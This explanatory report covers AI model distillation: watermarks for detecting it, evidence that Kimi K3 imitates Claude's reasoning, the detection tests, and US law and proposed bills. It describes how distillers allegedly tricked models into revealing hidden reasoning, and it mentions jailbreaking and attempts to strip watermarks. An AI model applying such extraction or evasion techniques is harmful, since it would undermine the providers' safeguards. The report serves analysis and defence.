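### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can test for distillation without relying on resemblance between models by planting a secret in its answers. The trace-rewriting method of Ma and colleagues can insert an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. A student trained on these traces learns the association, so the provider can ask a suspect model questions containing the trigger and check whether the target appears.

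With 20 questions, the method detected the watermark in 99% to 100% of trials with three student models. It raised false alarms in 2% of trials for one student and none for the other two. With five questions, detection fell to 55% for one student. The watermark survived paraphrasing, filtering and a more elaborate attempt to remove it, and all three made the student worse at mathematics. However, the filter was a crude way to look for a hidden phrase, because it deleted the text around every equals sign. Ma and colleagues also assumed that the distiller used a single teacher. A student that learned from several might absorb the watermark less well.

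An arbitrary secret is much better evidence than a similar style, because an independently trained model is unlikely to reproduce it. But it does not identify who collected the text. The student's developer might have bought a dataset without knowing its source, or picked up the answers from the web. A watermark placed only in hidden reasoning would avoid much of this doubt, since customers do not normally see that text. No lab has publicly reported finding its watermark in a rival's model.

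### The resemblance between Kimi K3 and Claude

The best public evidence about Kimi K3 came in August 2026 from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). The academic and security researchers had samples of the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they compared with the output of several open-weight models, including Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines.

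They gave each model 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and calculated how likely it was to write the next 16 tokens exactly as Claude had. If that probability is $p$, the model needs about $1/p$ attempts to produce the passage once. The table gives the median number of attempts, to the nearest power of ten:

| Model | To match Claude's reasoning, given its first 1% | To match Claude's visible answer, given all its reasoning |
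|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Kimi K2.6 | $10^{11}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $10^{11}$ | $10^{7}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $10^{14}$ | over $10^{14}$ |
| Inkling | $10^{16}$ | over $10^{14}$ |

Kimi K3 was 10,000 times more likely than DeepSeek's model, and a million times more likely than Inkling, to reproduce a fragment of Claude's reasoning. These ratios are large because small differences per token compound over 16 tokens. Kimi K3 would need ten billion attempts to reproduce the fragment, which corresponds to an average probability of about 24% per token, compared with 13% for DeepSeek's model and 10% for Inkling. Ten billion attempts is far too many to be practical, so none of the models had memorised Claude's reasoning.

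The resemblance was much stronger in the visible answers. On ten competition mathematics problems, Kimi K3 needed about 100 attempts to match 16 tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, even when it worked from its own reasoning. No other model would have matched them within 100 million attempts.

Starting Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Claude's (four to ten tokens in the published examples) also made its answers share more words and phrases with Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions. On science and mathematics questions, Kimi K3's overlap score rose from 0.16 to 0.31, while Inkling's rose from 0.21 to 0.22. Starting Kimi K3 with Inkling's reasoning did not make its answers significantly more like Inkling's.

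In a separate test on 90 problems, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 began to use some of Claude's characteristic phrases, such as "hmm let me reconsider", after a four-word opening from Claude. Longer openings had little further effect, so the opening seems to cue a style the models already have, as expected if part of their training data had been written in Claude's style. But a simple classifier could still distinguish Kimi K3's reasoning from Claude's almost perfectly.

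Kimi K3 is very large, and larger models are generally better at predicting any good text, so some of its lead may have nothing to do with Claude. Panfilov and colleagues also tested few questions, mostly technical ones, and could not be sure that their samples of hidden reasoning were exact or that every hosting company ran the models in the same way. They write that the analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack (*Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*) that "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior", though he added that the observations were consistent with distillation.

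The pattern partly fits Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and Z.ai, which Anthropic based on account records. It fits the accusation against DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek's models showed little resemblance. Those models may have finished training before the heavy traffic that Anthropic reported in July.

### Weaker signs

Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, a screenshot spread in which it introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then sampled the model's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. Repeated sampling is better evidence than a screenshot, which may show a rare answer or one that the user told the model to give.

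Even a model that often claims to be another company's chatbot may have learned to do so from chatbot text that its developer collected by accident, which is how xAI explained Grok's reference to OpenAI's policies. Claiming to be "Claude" is perhaps slightly stronger evidence of copying or distillation than claiming to be "ChatGPT", because a model that was only guessing would be more likely to choose the much better-known name. But Anthropic's coding tool signs many of the changes it makes to public software, so Claude's name is now common in public code.

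A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been copied or distilled from another, because developers can remove answers that mention another company from the training data, as the Olmo team did, or train the model on a few examples with the right name.

Uneven abilities are another doubtful sign of distillation. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 lagged far behind the leading models in mathematics and, in an independent British test, in hacking, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. The hacking gap could equally be evidence against distillation, because Anthropic says distillation can also improve a student model's hacking.

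### What a positive result establishes

| Test | What the examiner needs | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | Both models' weights | One model's weights came from the other | Who took them, and how |
| Fingerprint from the spread of weights | Both models' weights | An unusual similarity worth a closer look | Whether similar training methods caused it |
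| Reference-based detection | The suspect's token probabilities, an earlier version and the candidates' answers | Whose writing the suspect has moved towards most | Whether the real teacher was among the candidates |
| Distillation inference | The teacher's reasoning, the likely training questions and many shadow models | A model trained like the independent group would rarely match so well | Whether another teacher's reasoning would have the same effect |
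| Watermark | A secret planted before anyone collected the answers | The provider's text reached the training data | Who collected it, and whether the developer knew |
| Resemblance or a wrong name | The suspect's answers, and sometimes its token probabilities | A reason to investigate | Nearly everything else |

Only tests that compare two sets of weights can detect copied weights. The other tests examine outputs, and they can't distinguish a rival that got a teacher model's answers through the API from one that ran a stolen copy in private. The teacher's developer might be able to determine which happened if its server logs show that it sent those answers.

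## When copying a model is unlawful

Whether copying a model is unlawful depends on what the copier took and how, so proof that one model came from another is not enough to show that anyone broke the law. American law is clearest about stolen files and least clear about answers a customer collected through an account.

### Stolen weights and files

Federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors do not know it. A closed model's weights easily fit that definition, as do unpublished code, training recipes and chip designs. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who acquires a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. Competitors may lawfully work out how a product functions by studying it (reverse engineering) or discover the same thing independently.

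The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors convicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, of both offenses for stealing files that contained no weights. Stolen weights would make a simpler case, because a defendant could hardly claim that a file of a trillion numbers was part of an engineer's general knowledge. If the thief broke into the owner's machines, prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

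Trade secret protection weakens after a leak, because information that everyone can download is no longer secret. Copyright might then be the owner's best claim, and Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice over software that downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights. But it is doubtful that copyright covers weights, since an algorithm sets them and American law requires a human author.

Chinese law can protect weights too. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company whose camera app had a cartoon filter with nearly the same structure and weights as Douyin's. The court treated the copying as unfair competition.

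### Who owns a model's answers

Distillers copy a model's answers, which Sokhansanj argues no existing kind of intellectual property covers well. Copyright could protect a model's software, but distillers never receive it. The answers mostly have no copyright because they lack a human author. OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened any claim they might have, because their terms transfer whatever rights the company holds in the output to the customer. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS Intelligence helps them little, since human editors wrote the Westlaw notes that ROSS copied.

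Patent law is no better suited to claims against distillers. A distiller does not use a patented method merely by training a model on collected text, and Sokhansanj notes that the labs have not claimed otherwise.

Trade secret law might apply to copying a model through its answers. Ordinary answers are not secret, because the company sends them to anyone with an account. But one appeals court has accepted that a competitor can steal a secret by collecting enough public pieces of it. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a company kept a private database of life insurance prices and let the public request individual quotes online. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit allowed the trade secret claim to go ahead, even though anyone could look up a single quote. In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitors.

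In *Compulife*, every insurance quote came from the secret database, and the competitors collected enough quotes to rebuild part of it. Alibaba's alleged collection of 151 million exchanges with Claude is different, because no number of Claude's ordinary answers would reproduce its weights. Sokhansanj adds that *Compulife* also involved allegations of copied software code. A lab relying on the case would have to argue that its secret is the model's behaviour, which it sells to the public.

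Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection, and Sokhansanj accepted in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain it in full. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both described campaigns that had extracted it. The labs do not show this text to ordinary customers and try to block attempts to get it. If the distillers tricked the models into revealing it, as the labs allege, Sokhansanj's reasoning now favours the labs. A distiller could reply that the service sent the text in response to a request, and that studying a product's output is reverse engineering. According to Sokhansanj, a recent lawsuit included a trade secret claim over jailbreaking (wording requests to get round a model's rules), but the parties settled before the judge reached it.

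### Contract terms

The leading labs' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. A lab can close the account of a customer who does so and sue for damages, but the contract binds only those who accepted it. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. A developer who finds Claude's answers in a public dataset has not agreed to those terms. An American judgment would be hard to collect from a Chinese company even if the company had accepted the terms.

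Courts might also refuse to enforce such a term. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed the social network X's suit against Bright Data, which had scraped public posts. He held that X could not use its terms to give itself a private version of copyright that Congress had not granted. A distiller could make the same argument about answers that copyright doesn't protect, though it would be a less sympathetic defendant if it had lied to get its accounts.

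### False accounts and hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids people to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who searched a police database in return for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. People exceed their access only when they enter a part of the system that is closed to them. On that reasoning, a customer who asks Claude ordinary questions and trains a rival model on the answers breaks a contract but does not violate the CFAA.

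Getting past a barrier to collect data can be unlawful. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of defendants who had used other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Sokhansanj considers this the more promising basis for legal action against mass distillation. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports this view. The Ninth Circuit found that a company had broken the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses.

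The methods that labs accuse distillers of using therefore differ in legal risk. Using a stolen API key closely resembles the conduct in *Cuomo*, and returning under new names after a ban resembles that in *Power Ventures*. The law is less clear for a developer who merely gives a false country when opening its own account, because the company did give that account access. The CFAA probably does not cover a developer who opens an account honestly and then breaks the rule against training rival models.

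Prosecutors would also have to show who got past the barrier, since a reseller may have used stolen keys without telling its customers.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether training a model on a closed model's answers is unlawful. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times, states flatly that distillation "is not illegal".

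### The argument that mass extraction is theft

Labs spend billions of dollars building frontier models and recover the money by charging for access. Just Security argues that this works only if others can't take the models' abilities. A company that uses thousands of false accounts to collect a model's outputs, and then gives away a model trained on them, damages the owner's business much as a thief with the weights would. The distiller has also lied about who it is, unlike a person who buys a product and studies it openly. Trade secret law names misrepresentation as one of the improper means, and *Compulife* shows that taking millions of pieces of information can be improper even if each piece is publicly available.

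Just Security also responds to the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that authors can sue American labs in American courts, and have done so, while Chinese labs have faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. The article adds that the Chinese military has bought dozens of systems built on DeepSeek's models, so it could gain abilities taken from American models. The American government has reason to prevent that even if American labs have behaved badly.

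This argument is persuasive about the false accounts, on which Sokhansanj largely agrees, but less so about ownership. A court would need some idea of how much ability had moved from one model to the other to treat the abilities as stolen property, and outside estimates vary widely. A property right in a model's behaviour would also bind universities and start-ups that had opened honest accounts. Sokhansanj objects that the labs, which learned from public text, open-source software and published research, could then stop everyone else from learning from their models.

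Just Security prefers sanctions, which the government can impose without a trial, to prosecution for theft. It calls it a "novel question" whether extracted answers qualify as trade secrets, and notes that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

### Employees who change employers

Engineers who change jobs may take their skills with them, but not their employer's secrets. Nearly all noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, where most of the leading American labs are based. A lab that loses a researcher to a rival therefore has to show that the researcher also took a particular secret.

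Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

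xAI tried again with a complaint that centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case permanently. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any of its secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Asking a candidate about past work does not amount to asking for secrets. Only an appeal could revive the case. xAI has also sued Li himself, who denies wrongdoing.

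Lin did not decide whether anyone had taken code, but her rulings make it hard to sue a rival over know-how without evidence of what the rival itself did. Companies rarely have evidence of a competitor's internal discussions. Ding's prosecutors did not need such evidence because he had copied the files to his own account.

### Washington's proposals

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 promised to share intelligence with American labs, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promises resembled the measures that had failed to stop twenty years of Chinese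 intellectual property theft.

Coordination is difficult because competitors who exchange information may violate antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one they issued in 2014 to reassure companies that share information about cyberattacks. Sokhansanj also supports antitrust protection for coordination.

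Congress has considered tougher measures. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives on 15 April. A week later the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. The original bill would punish a "model extraction attack", meaning unauthorised use of a closed American model's abilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also do one of three things:

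- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers.

Any one of these is enough, so a developer could qualify without opening any false accounts. Officials could infer a developer's purpose from the pattern of its requests and from how their timing matched the development of its own model.

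The government would have 180 days to identify attackers and would then publish their names. Officials would vote on whether to add attackers identified after that first assessment to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze the attackers' American assets.

The bill describes foreign companies as acquiring weights and architectures through extraction attacks, although ordinary querying does not yield a copy of either. It targets any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only those in China. A French start-up that trained on GPT's answers against OpenAI's terms could therefore appear on the public list, but an American company that did the same could not. The bill would therefore not affect xAI, which Musk says partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

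The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill's general framework but wants a narrower definition, stricter standards of evidence and protection for legitimate research. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports similar criticisms from unnamed experts, who argue that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and may change often. The experts would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence against each company named. With those changes, the French start-up would be safe unless it had lied to get its account. FDD Action (2026) supports the bill and says the bill closes a loophole that lets China avoid the limits on chip exports.

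A Senate bill followed on 5 August, when Republicans Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act. It would also have the government identify and expose foreign distillers, and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to Hagerty's office. A milder House bill of 22 October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST, a federal standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

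None of the three bills was law by early December. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill. In early December congressional leaders agreed to put three other bills, on chips and chip-making equipment, into the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* mentions none on distillation. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, and the BLADE Act has Democratic sponsors who could reintroduce it.

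### Sanctions and China's threat to retaliate

The administration does not need a new law to punish distillers. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had listed nobody for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

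On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The department cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips but gave no details of any violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said it would challenge it. No public sanction or listing has yet cited distillation.

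A listing might not stop a distiller. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Z.ai was distilling Claude about a year and a half later. A company that uses resellers and false names can get a model's answers without an American export licence. A listing does more to cut off a company's chips, which the November rule on overseas data centres also restricts.

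Washington has not yet openly punished a Chinese company for distillation, so the countermeasures China's commerce ministry threatened in September remain untested. Just Security expects retaliation against American labs would achieve little, because they sell little in China. It considers Chinese limits on exports of critical minerals a greater risk, since the United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

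### Effects on lawful distillation and open-weight models

The measures differ in how well they would protect the legitimate distillation and open-weight models that the White House says it supports:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on lawful distillation | Effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April memorandum | In effect | None directly, though labs may check heavy users more closely | None directly |
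| House model theft bill | Not law | Permits whatever each lab's terms allow | Training on open-weight models remains legal, but foreign developers who break a closed lab's terms risk sanctions |
| BLADE Act | Not law | Depends on how strictly officials define an attack | Foreign developers accused of an attack risk export controls and sanctions |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Not law | Voluntary standards could make access checks stricter | None directly |
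| Entity List | Nobody listed for distillation | None for companies not on the list | Listed companies lose American chips and technology unless they get a licence |
| Asset freezes | Nobody sanctioned for distillation | None for companies not under sanctions | American companies could not do business with the developer |

Under the House bill, private contracts would determine whether distillation is lawful. The labs could then narrow what foreign researchers may do by rewriting their terms, without a vote in Congress.

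Asset freezes would be the most disruptive measure for Americans who use Chinese open-weight models. An Entity List designation mainly limits what Americans may send to a company, so a start-up could probably keep running weights it had already downloaded. A freeze would also affect payments, hosting and licences, and Just Security warns that it would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on these models. The sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", but it is unclear whether that covers model weights. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models.
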